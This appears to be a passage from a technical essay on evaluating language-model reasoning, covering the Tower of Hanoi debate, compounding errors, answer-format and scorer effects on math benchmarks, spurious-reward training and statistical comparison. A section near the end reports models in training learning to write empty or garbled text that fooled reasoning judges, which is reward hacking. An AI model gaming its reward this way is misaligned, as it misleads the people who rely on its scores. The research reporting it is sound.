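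In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They added that, on the rest, the models mostly used far fewer tokens than the limit allowed and made their first wrong move early, typically around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. At 10 tokens per move, the first mistake with eight disks comes only about 500 tokens into the list, so running out of tokens can't have caused it.

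### Stopping before the limit

Lawsen also makes a weaker form of the argument, that models cut their answers short because the full list would be too long. One response to the Hanoi puzzle included the sentence "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, an essay written within days of the Apple paper, repeated the Hanoi test and found similar behaviour. Given nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote a wrong list of moves without working through them.

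This would explain why the reasoning got shorter on the largest puzzles. It also fits the early mistakes, since a list written without any working is likely to go wrong quickly. Shojaee and colleagues analyzed only responses in the requested format, which should have excluded outright refusals, but a carelessly written list would still have counted as a failure. For nine disks or more, their evidence therefore rules out the token limit as the cause but leaves open whether the models could have done better by working through the moves. The essay's observation doesn't cover the failures at seven and eight disks.

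Two later experiments tested those sizes. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) asked for complete solutions with up to eight disks. No response was truncated, and the paper concludes that token limits were not the main constraint. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) kept each response short by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. With ten attempts at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks, often moving back and forth without breaking any rules.

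Short requests remove the need for a long response, but the model still has to get hundreds of moves right in total. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against running out of room as the explanation, but weaker evidence that the model can't reason.

### Puzzles with no solution

Lawsen's second objection was correct. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The original test included such puzzles and marked every answer wrong, even if the model recognized that the puzzle was impossible.

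Shojaee and colleagues now report only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They argue that their conclusion stands because the models mostly failed starting at three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves. Neither the length of that solution nor the size of the search explains the failures well. Three pairs and a boat have only 2^7 = 128 possible arrangements by the formula in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), and many of those break the rules.

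Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it only solvable puzzles. It had little trouble with the two-person boat that Apple had used for three pairs. With a four-person boat, it reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs, which can take 200 moves. It did worst with four and five pairs and a three-person boat, where there are few valid solutions. Length is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, since the model failed on puzzles with much shorter solutions than others it solved.

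### Small errors over many steps

Occasional mistakes can make accuracy fall steeply as calculations get longer, even if a model has enough tokens and the ability to do each step. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, its chance of getting all *t* steps right is *p*^*t*. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve the Tower of Hanoi 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven and 8% with eight. Long sums have the same problem, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong.

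This also weakens the argument from early mistakes. At a fixed error rate of 1% per move, the first mistake in any long puzzle comes after about 100 moves on average. That is 10% of the way through a ten-disk solution, but only because the solution is so long.

Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the errors by running DeepSeek-R1 with greedy decoding. The model did slightly worse, with accuracy collapsing at eight disks, where sampling had given 18.2% before collapsing at nine. The experiment shows that random sampling wasn't the main cause. Errors may still have accumulated, because greedy decoding makes mistakes too and can leave reasoning models stuck in loops.

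The models probably made more errors per move on the larger puzzles. A model that solves five disks 95% of the time must get about 99.8% of its moves right, and if that rate held, it would solve eight disks about 66% of the time. Accuracy fell much more steeply than that.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a similar decline in a test of simple addition. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99, then named one word at a time. The model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group they tested, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

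The models also became less accurate as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with prewritten ones and varied how many were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower when more of those answers were wrong, so earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not.

Sinha and colleagues then gave reasoning models many words at once and measured how many they could add up in one response with at least 80% accuracy. The last column below converts each result into accuracy per step, assuming a constant error rate.

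| Model | Steps in one response | Accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

Less than 0.2 points of accuracy per step separates the model that reaches 120 steps from the one that reaches 2,176. A tight token limit would have hidden most of the difference in steps. At 10 tokens per step, a limit of 2,048 tokens would have stopped the first three models at about 200 steps and made them look equally good.

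Apple's team found that giving models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help, and took this as further evidence of a limit on reasoning. Sinha and colleagues conclude instead that the models know what to do but make mistakes doing it. Their results support this for addition. The evidence is weaker for the puzzles, because numbers can be added in any order, while each Hanoi move depends on the position left by the one before.

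### Asking for a program

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The models succeeded with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise figure. Listing every move would have taken about 328,000 tokens.

Letting a model write a program avoids the token limit, but it also removes the long calculation. A Tower of Hanoi program for 15 disks is hardly different from one for three, and a model may have seen it many times in training. Shojaee and colleagues disallowed tools for this reason, comparing them to software that does a student's integrals in an exam. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* counters that choosing to write a program instead of a thousand moves is a sign of intelligence.

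*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a Communications of the ACM article that sides with Apple, accepts that many people also fail with eight disks, but argues that this is why we invented computers. That is a good argument against a model that has to write every move itself, but it is also a good reason to let the model use a computer.

For arithmetic, what is measured changes even more. A program that multiplies two 20-digit numbers needs only one line, and the computer does all the calculation. The score then measures whether the model can set up the problem and report the result. That is the right test for a product with a calculator, but it provides almost no evidence of how well the model multiplies.

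Some tools don't reduce how much a model has to write. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained models to use an external memory and tested them on larger problems than those in training. The improvement was more limited on the Tower of Hanoi than on other tasks, and the paper notes that the models still had to write an exponentially growing list of moves.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) still had models produce every move, but in separate calls. Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each call produced one move from the current position, so no response had to be long. The system discarded responses that showed signs of error, such as a faulty format, and repeated each call until one move was *k* votes ahead of every other.

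If a call is right with probability *p* and all wrong calls agree on the same move, the right move wins with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

At *p* = 0.99, a single call per move would have almost no chance of completing a million moves without an error. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance of a perfect solution to about 34%, and a lead of four raises it to about 99%. Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models without special reasoning training were good enough. The result measures the whole system, in which software splits up the task, passes each position to the next call and counts the votes.

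## Can better formatting be mistaken for better reasoning after training?

Training can change how a model formats its answers as well as how often they are right. If the scorer recognizes only some formats, a change in format can raise or lower the score even when the answers are right just as often as before.

In *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Zhou found both effects in one model. Zhou rescored the Qwen3 models after CRISP training, which shortens their reasoning. One copy of the model is told to be concise, and a second learns to write the same way without the instruction. After 100 training steps, the 8B model's typical response to a MATH-500 problem shrank from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 under the three scorers Zhou used on the untrained models.

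| Model | CRISP training | Scorer A ("Answer:" only) | Scorer B ("Answer:" or box) | Scorer C (Math-Verify) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Before | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-8B | After | 84.97% | 85.70% | 93.00% |
| Qwen3-14B | Before | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-14B | After | 84.17% | 84.55% | 91.00% |

Qwen3-8B gains 66.42 points under scorer A and loses 3.35 under scorer C. Of that gain, 58.87 points must come from the model writing the "Answer:" line that the prompt asked for, instead of only a box. Zhou attributes the gain to simpler notation, such as 1/2 in place of a typeset fraction, which is easier to match as text, but scorer B compares text the same way and rises by only 7.55 points.

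The same habit explains the loss under scorer C. Many trained responses ended with an "Answer:" line and had no box. With its default settings, Math-Verify extracts the answer from such a line only if it is a number or an arithmetic expression that starts with a digit. It missed names, words such as "north", multiple-choice letters, and fractions or sets without LaTeX markers.

Zhou then added a second pass that puts whatever follows "Answer:" into a box and runs Math-Verify again. After training, this pass recovered 129 of the 8B model's 4,000 responses and 219 of the 14B model's, raising their scores to about 96.2% and 96.5%. Before training, it adds at most 0.73 points. Over training, the 8B model therefore lost less than one point, and the 14B model gained between one and two.

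### What a reward teaches

In CRISP, the new answer format was a side effect of brevity. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a common way to train models in mathematics, the scorer's verdicts drive the training directly:

1. The model writes several responses to the same problem, often 16.
2. The scorer gives each response a reward of 1 if it marks the answer right and 0 if it doesn't.
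3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. GRPO, a popular algorithm, subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that the tokens in responses with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in responses with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose eight of 16 responses have the right answer, but only four of those put it in a box, and the scorer reads only boxes. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The four boxed right answers get an advantage of +1.73, and the other 12 responses get −0.58. Each of the four unboxed right answers gets the same penalty as a wrong answer. The reward requires both a right answer and a box, so training makes both more likely.

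A model can probably learn to put its answer in a box much faster than it learns mathematics. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) cites an observation by Xiaomi's developers that the first training steps mainly taught their model to format its output for the answer extractor. If the evaluator then uses the same extractor, better formatting and better mathematics both raise the score.

### Seven papers with low starting scores

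In 2025, several papers reported that models improved at mathematics with very little training data or with useless rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven of them in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025). In most, the model's score before training was well below the scores that Qwen or independent evaluators had published for the same model. In several, even the trained model scored below those published figures. They suggest that unsuitable formats, parsing, temperatures and token limits had lowered the starting scores, so better settings could have produced much of the gain without training.

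The best-known of the seven is *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times, each time with a different reward rule. They measured the untrained model at 49.4% on MATH-500, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured it at 64.3%. The table compares the trained scores with both figures.

| What earned the reward | Score after training | Points above 49.4% | Points above 64.3% |
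|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| The right answer to a single training problem | 75.4% | 26.0 | 11.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Chance (half of all responses) | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any box with something in it | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

With the higher starting score, the gain from correct rewards halves and the gain from rewarding boxes disappears. But the last column mixes two evaluations, because Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and didn't rerun the trained models. Some of Qwen's official scores also came from prompts with worked examples, which the trained models may not have had. Chandak and colleagues concede that the comparison isn't fully fair, but argue that training should at least beat an improvement that requires no training.

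In the comments on the essay, a reader objected that a better evaluation might add about 15 points to every score, before and after training, and leave the gains intact. The authors agreed that rerunning everything under one setup would be ideal, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers hadn't released their trained models. Their main point was that if different settings alone can raise accuracy, a higher score doesn't show that training improved reasoning. The reader then suggested concluding only that the papers gave insufficient evidence for their claims, not that the claims were false.

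The evidence supports the narrower conclusion. Even so, a uniform 15-point increase is unlikely, because it would put the model trained with correct rewards at about 93%, while Qwen's own instruction-trained version scored 82.9% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests. The true gains are probably between the two columns.

### What changed in Qwen2.5-Math

Shao and colleagues' own experiments confirm that the untrained model's score was sensitive to the prompt. They tested the model on MATH-500 with five prompts. The last column below divides accuracy by the share of responses with a readable answer, assuming that unreadable responses were marked wrong.

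| Prompt | Accuracy | Readable answers | Accuracy on readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% | 63% |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 72.1% | 77% |
| The prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo, another training project | 63.2% | 85.4% | 74% |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues' prompt | 61.6% | 93.1% | 66% |
| Meaningless Latin filler text | 68.8% | 84.1% | 82% |

The filler text raised accuracy by 19.4 points, almost as much as training with random rewards. Other random passages didn't always help, so this one was partly a lucky choice. When Shao and colleagues trained the model with each of the first three prompts, it reached similar final accuracy with all three. The reported gain was therefore largest for the prompt with the lowest starting score.

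Answer readability explains only part of these differences. The "Math Problem:" prompt produced fewer readable answers than the default prompt but more correct ones, so it must also have changed how the model solved the problems.

One such change may be less repetition. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), another of the seven papers, found that up to about 20% of the untrained model's MATH-500 responses repeated themselves, close to the 21.1% with no readable answer under the default prompt. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4% without training. The paper concludes that training on one problem gains a lot by fixing the format, but also adds something that a worked example or a reward for format doesn't easily provide.

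Training also changed how often the model used code. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained Python code, which the model couldn't run. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Making every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4%, again without training. Training with most of the reward rules, including the random one, eventually raised the share of responses with code to 90% or more.

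Shao and colleagues also rewarded boxed answers only in responses without Python, and the model no longer improved. If clearer formatting had caused the whole 13.8-point gain, the model should still have improved. Rewarding boxed answers seems to have helped largely by making code more common. But code responses also tended to repeat themselves less, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a better method from the effect of finishing the response.

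Random rewards favour no response over another on average, so it is surprising that they change anything. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far training can move a token's probability from its previous value. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.02 reaches its upper bound at 0.024, while a token at 0.85 has an upper bound of 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1. Clipping therefore restrains increases in unlikely tokens more than in likely ones, and training strengthens the model's existing tendencies. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement.

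Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler setting, where a model chose between two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards whichever action the model already preferred, while REINFORCE, an older algorithm, did not. Strengthening existing habits helps Qwen2.5-Math because one of them, writing code, is useful. Random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues write that random rewards can produce large gains in Qwen models that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

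### Testing both versions under one setup

Hochlehnert and colleagues avoided the essay's main weakness by running publicly available models themselves, before and after training. They used the same software throughout, tuned the decoding settings for each method and recognized equivalent answers. They averaged scores over ten runs on AIME and three on MATH-500. The table shows some of their results, in percent.

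| Starting model | Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Before further training | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| | Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| | FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| | DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Before further training | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| | SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 | 10.7 | 76.9 |
| | LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
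| | Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| | Qwen's instruction-trained version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before further training | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| | SimpleRL-Zoo | 14.0 | 4.3 | 77.9 |
| | Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |
| | Qwen's instruction-trained version | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |

R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had already been trained on the output of a reasoning model, and most attempts to improve it further with reinforcement learning added little. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. DeepScaleR was the only model in this group that clearly improved across the tests.

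The two Qwen2.5 models in the table are base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. They gained 12 to 19 points on MATH-500, far more than chance could produce over three runs, and the tolerant scoring makes it unlikely that misread answers explain the gains. Some of the improvement may still come from learning to finish a response, since the Qwen2.5-Math models had a limit of 4,096 tokens.

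A base model lacks more than mathematical skill, and ordinary instruction training also closes much of the gap. Qwen's instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat all three reinforcement-learning versions on MATH-500. Those three gained almost nothing on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting to older tests.

### Familiar problems or readable answers?

A later paper, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), instead attributes the gains from useless rewards to contamination, meaning that Qwen2.5 had already seen the test problems. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) tested for this by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word for 21.2% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

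Wu and colleagues nevertheless reject contamination as the main cause. On one set of reasoning problems that neither model could complete from memory, random rewards raised Qwen's score from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. They argue that poor rewards work when a model is already good at the task, as measured by pass@k.

But a model that can solve the problems and often fails to give a readable answer would also have a high pass@k. It needs only one readable right answer in *k* attempts, while unreadable answers lower its pass@1. Their MATH-500 results do not rule out this explanation. Qwen2.5-7B started at 40.8%, far below the 64.6% reported by Hochlehnert and colleagues. It reached 57.5% with random rewards, 57.0% with rewards for wrong answers and 55.3% with rewards for format. All three results are below 64.6%, whereas rewards for correct answers took the model to 71.0%.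 Two methods that needed no reference answers also took it past 64.6%. Rewarding its most common answer took it to 69.4%, and training it to be more certain of its own output took it to 70.8%.

Lyu measured the effect of format directly by scoring saved outputs from before and after training in two ways. One used extractors copied from public code, most of which look for a box first. The other used a single extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer in a box or in the text. The difference between the two gains is the format gain:

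format gain = gain under the public extractor − gain under the extractor that reads both.

Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, trained on mathematics but tested on general multiple-choice questions, format accounted for 82% of the average gain of 22.5 points, leaving 4.0. The estimate was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses. On 500 science questions, one trained model gained 30.6 points with two extractors that accepted only boxed answers, but 1.0 point with an extractor that also accepted letters in the text. However, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain in a 32-billion-parameter pair whose base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked.

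The result for mathematics was different. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, at least 96% of the outputs with a readable answer contained a box both before and after training, and the format gain under box-only extractors was close to zero. This doesn't contradict the many unreadable answers in *Spurious Rewards*, because Lyu's extractor marks a response as wrong if it never states an answer. When a model learns to stop repeating itself and give an answer, the improvement is therefore measured as a real gain, not a format gain.

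Other models and scorers can produce a different result. Lyu cites Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), who ran their own training and found that most of the gain under a strict scorer came from its scores catching up with those of a lenient one.

### When the scorer's errors become part of the training

A false negative in an ordinary test only lowers the score, but in training it also discourages the model from writing a correct solution. Huang and colleagues measured this effect by training Qwen2.5-7B on the same problems, once with Math-Verify alone as the scorer and once with their hybrid of Math-Verify and a small judge model.

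| Scorer used for rewards | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 92.8% | 80.0% | 55.0% |
| Math-Verify, then a judge | 93.3% | 82.4% | 57.3% |

The hybrid took 25.7% more training time, but training longer with Math-Verify alone didn't close the gap. On a set of general science questions, where the rules accepted only 47% of correct answers, the hybrid's advantage grew to 3.6 points. *TinyV* also reports more effective training after correcting false negatives. The size of the benefit is uncertain because Huang and colleagues chose the best version from each run, and the half-point difference on GSM8K could easily be due to chance.

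The effect of a scoring error depends on whether the model can learn to cause or avoid it. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which are unrelated to what the model writes, from systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the response. A model can't learn to avoid random errors. But if a scorer rejects answers that end in a full stop, one of the main faults Xin found, the model can learn to leave out the full stop, which raises its score without improving its mathematics.

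Systematic false positives can do more damage. Huang and colleagues gave their judge extra training in recognizing correct answers, after which it accepted 62% of the correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected, up from 49%. But a model trained with this judge in the hybrid averaged only 55.6%, barely better than with the rules alone. They compared the judge's rewards with GPT-4o's verdicts and found that the model had learned to write patterns that the judge wrongly accepted.

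Further tests showed that empty characters or garbled text could fool every judge that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Judges that gave only a verdict were much harder to fool, and when Huang and colleagues trained a model with one of them, they did not find the model exploiting it. Checking a judge on ordinary saved responses can easily miss this weakness, because a model may start writing such text only after being rewarded for it.

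## How can an evaluator find and correct these errors?

An evaluator who has saved a model's responses can find many scoring errors without running the model again. The first checks below need only the saved text, the later ones need new responses, and the last may need new software.

### Checks in order of cost

| Check | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Count truncated and unparsed responses | Many hit the token limit | The limit is too low, or the model is looping |
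| | Many finished but have no readable answer | The extractor doesn't recognize the model's format |
| Rescore the saved responses with a second scorer | The scores differ | At least one scorer is misjudging answers |
| Read a sample by hand | Some verdicts are wrong | The score needs correcting, or the scorer needs repair |
| Raise the token limit | The score rises | The old limit was cutting off useful work |
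| | The score stays level and truncation persists | Many of the truncated responses are probably loops |
| Repeat with several seeds | The scores vary widely | A single run is too noisy to rely on |
| Change the engine | The score moves more than it does between seeds | The engines probably differ in their prompts or default settings |

Verma ranks similar checks by how much work they take and how large the effects were in the book's experiments, starting with the decoding settings and the token limit.

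A count of unparsed responses can be misleadingly low. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026), an audit of scorers for tests with images, found that some scorers fill in an answer when parsing fails, sometimes by choosing an option at random. On one medical test, this added 9.7 points to the score of the model Pixtral. Evaluators should therefore also count how many answers the scorer filled in.

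The second scorer should work differently from the first, because two last-number rules would make the same mistakes. Rescoring is also a sensible precaution after any change to the scorer. In *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026), the parser gained support for ratios and grouped digits partway through the experiment. Rescoring all 804 outputs later changed no verdicts.

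Reading the responses can reveal scoring faults that look like real effects in the totals. In a test run for *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a misleading hint seemed to reduce the number of correct answers from 154 out of 400 to zero. But every response marked wrong contained the correct answer, followed by a source marker that the prompt required and the parser had kept as part of the answer. With the marker deleted, the same parser marked all 800 responses correct, so the hint had affected only how often the model wrote the marker.

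A hand-checked sample should include responses that the scorer marked right. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), one of the researchers read 88 GSM8K responses and agreed with the extractor on all of them. However, the program had marked each one wrong or failed to read it, so the check couldn't find false positives.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent errors into three groups: the model was wrong, the scorer rejected a right answer, or the problem or its reference answer was faulty. A better scorer fixes only the second group. For the third, the evaluator has to correct or remove the faulty problems for every model in the comparison.

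With greedy decoding, an evaluator can test a higher token limit by rerunning only the truncated responses. With sampling, this tends to inflate the score, because the model gets a second attempt at the problems where its first ran too long. The evaluator can avoid this by continuing the saved text instead of starting again. Verma recommends using a separate set of problems to find the lowest limit whose accuracy is within a stated tolerance of the level where accuracy stops rising.

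Repeated attempts at each problem have diminishing returns. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a test where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the problems. Compared with one attempt per problem, two reduce the variance of the score by a third, and four reduce it by half. No number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which problems are on the test.

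Changing the engine comes last because it takes the most work, but it can reveal a faulty default shared by every repeated run. If the score changes, the evaluator should compare the exact prompts and decoding settings before attributing the change to rounding.

### Correcting a score from a hand-checked sample

Suppose a scorer marks 80% of 1,319 responses right, or about 1,055, and the other 264 wrong. The evaluator draws 100 responses at random from each group and reads them. Among those marked right, 1 is wrong. Among those marked wrong, 12 are right. The corrected accuracy is

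0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.12 = 0.816, or 81.6%.

This is only an estimate, because another 200 responses would give slightly different counts. Its standard error is

√(0.80² × 0.99 × 0.01 / 100 + 0.20² × 0.12 × 0.88 / 100) = 0.0103,

or about one percentage point. The 95% interval runs from about 79.6% to 83.6%, which includes the original 80%. The audit shows that the scorer rejects some right answers, but not that its errors lowered the score overall.

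The responses marked right contribute more of the uncertainty (0.80 points, against 0.65 for those marked wrong) because there are four times as many of them, even though the evaluator found only one error among them. The formula also understates the uncertainty when errors are this rare. One error in 100 is compatible with a true rate as high as 5.4%, which would put the accuracy at about 78%. Any further reading should therefore concentrate on the responses marked right, since reading all 264 marked wrong would remove only the smaller part of the uncertainty.

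*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects scores using error rates measured on a separate set of labelled responses. In the notation of the first section, where *n* is the false negative rate and *p* the false positive rate, the correction is

*A* = (observed accuracy − *p*) / (1 − *n* − *p*).

The audit above implies that *n* is about 2.9% and *p* about 4.3%, which gives the same 81.6%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the scorer does little better than guessing. Using the same error rates for several models also assumes that the scorer errs equally often on all of them.

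Error rates can differ greatly between models. On one set of science questions, the regex that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used found no answer in 97.6% of responses from the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM, but it found one in practically all responses from the 9-billion version. Each model in a comparison therefore needs its own audit. Suppose a second model also scores 80%, but 40 of its 100 sampled "wrong" answers are right. Its corrected accuracy is 87.2%, and applying the first model's error rates would hide a gap of 5.6 points between the two. A model also needs a new audit after further training or a change of prompt, since either can change how it writes its answers.

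When two models' scores are corrected using separate audits, the difference between the scores carries the error from both. If each corrected score has a standard error of one point, the difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a gap of less than about three points could be due to chance. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), separate corrections reduced the difference between two experimental conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. The paper recommends a paired audit where possible, which for two models means checking their responses to the same problems.

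### Comparing two models on the same problems

In a paired comparison, the evaluator checks which problems each model solved, not just how many. Suppose models A and B score 90.0% and 91.5% on the same 1,319 problems.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 1,157 | 30 |
| A wrong | 50 | 82 |

The 1,239 problems on which the models had the same result don't affect the difference. It comes from the other 80, of which B solved 50 and A solved 30. If *b* and *c* are these two counts and *N* is the number of problems, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*N*, or 1.5 points, and its standard error is

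√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*) / *N* = 0.68 points.

The difference is more than twice its standard error, so chance alone would rarely produce it. If the scores were treated as coming from separate tests, the standard error would be 1.13 points and the same difference would be inconclusive. Pairing the scores by problem reduces the standard error because problems that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Miller calls this gain in precision "free" because it needs no new responses.

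McNemar's test uses the same two counts to calculate the probability of a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 if each of the 80 problems were equally likely to favour either model. That probability is about 3%.

If each model attempts each problem several times, the evaluator should average the attempts at each problem before comparing models, because five attempts at one problem are not five independent problems. Averaging can also make the comparison much more sensitive. In an example with 164 programming problems in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, the smallest significant difference is 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

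Many small gaps between scores remain inconclusive. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared five small open models on GSM8K and three other benchmarks. Seven pairs of scores were within two points of each other. Six of these differences were not significant on any of four statistical tests, and the seventh was significant on some tests but not others.

Ranking many models creates more chances for a difference to arise by luck, so the threshold for significance has to be stricter. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied a stricter threshold to nine models' published scores on a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas couldn't use a paired test, which compares models question by question and might have separated more of them.

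A statistically significant result doesn't show that the scoring was fair. On eighth-grade problems, Powers and colleagues found a 65-point gap between Gemma 3 and Phi-3. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10⁹⁰ comparisons, but they hadn't read the transcripts, so they couldn't rule out a poorly suited prompt as the cause.

### Identical settings, or the best for each model?

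Researchers disagree about what makes a comparison fair. Hochlehnert and colleagues tune the temperature and top-p for each model, while Verma recommends the same decoding rule and token limit for every model, unless the experiment is about those settings. For prompts, Verma accepts either the same text for every model or each model's own template, and notes that the two designs "answer different questions".

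Testing models with identical settings shows which does better under those particular conditions. This suits a company that will run whichever model it chooses with fixed settings and a fixed token limit. The comparison can also be misleading, because greedy decoding may be harmless for one model but cause another to repeat the same text over and over.

Testing each model at its best settings shows how well it can do when set up properly, which is usually what readers want from a claim about ability. But the comparison can be unfair if a researcher puts more effort into one model, for example by trying twenty settings for a new model and only one for its rival.

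Powers and colleagues gave three models the same decoding settings and token limit, but turned off thinking mode for Qwen3 because its reasoning could use up much of the limit before it answered. Their results compare the models under those constraints and don't show what Qwen3 could do with thinking on and a higher token limit.

For a claim about ability, it is better to tune each model's settings than to use identical settings for all of them. The tuning should use problems outside the test set and the same number of trials for each model. The evaluator should use the same test problems and scorer for every model, and the scorer should accept every format the models use. Pape and colleagues also advise running all the models in one engine, which can still use a different temperature for each. If the ranking changes between identical and tuned settings, the evaluator should report both results.

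### What to report

The three sets of recommendations overlap but emphasize different parts of the process.

| Item | Verma | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Pape and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version of the model and tokenizer | – | Exact model file and numerical precision |
| Prompt | Full text and template, with the order of any examples | Full text, using the model's own chat template if it is instruction-trained | How the template was applied |
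| Decoding | All settings, stop rules and seeds | Settings tuned for each model | All settings |
| Length | Limit, actual lengths, share truncated and reasons for stopping | A limit high enough to avoid truncation | – |
| Scoring | Exact extractor and comparison rule, treatment of missing answers, and a hand check | A scorer that recognizes equivalent answers | – |
| Variation | Uncertainty from repeated runs or separate groups of problems | Mean and standard deviation, from at least ten seeds on small tests | Variation between runs, separate from variation between engines |
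| Software and hardware | Engine version, kernels, caching, batching and GPU | A packaged copy of the software and a standard machine | Engine version, optimizations and hardware |
| Data to keep or release | Raw responses and the score on each problem | Code, prompts and responses | The score on each problem |

Verma's list is the most complete for arithmetic because it covers the extractor and truncation in detail. For models that run on a company's servers, Pape and colleagues add that evaluators should record the provider, the exact model name, the date and every setting they sent, and repeat important tests, because the company may change the system without notice.

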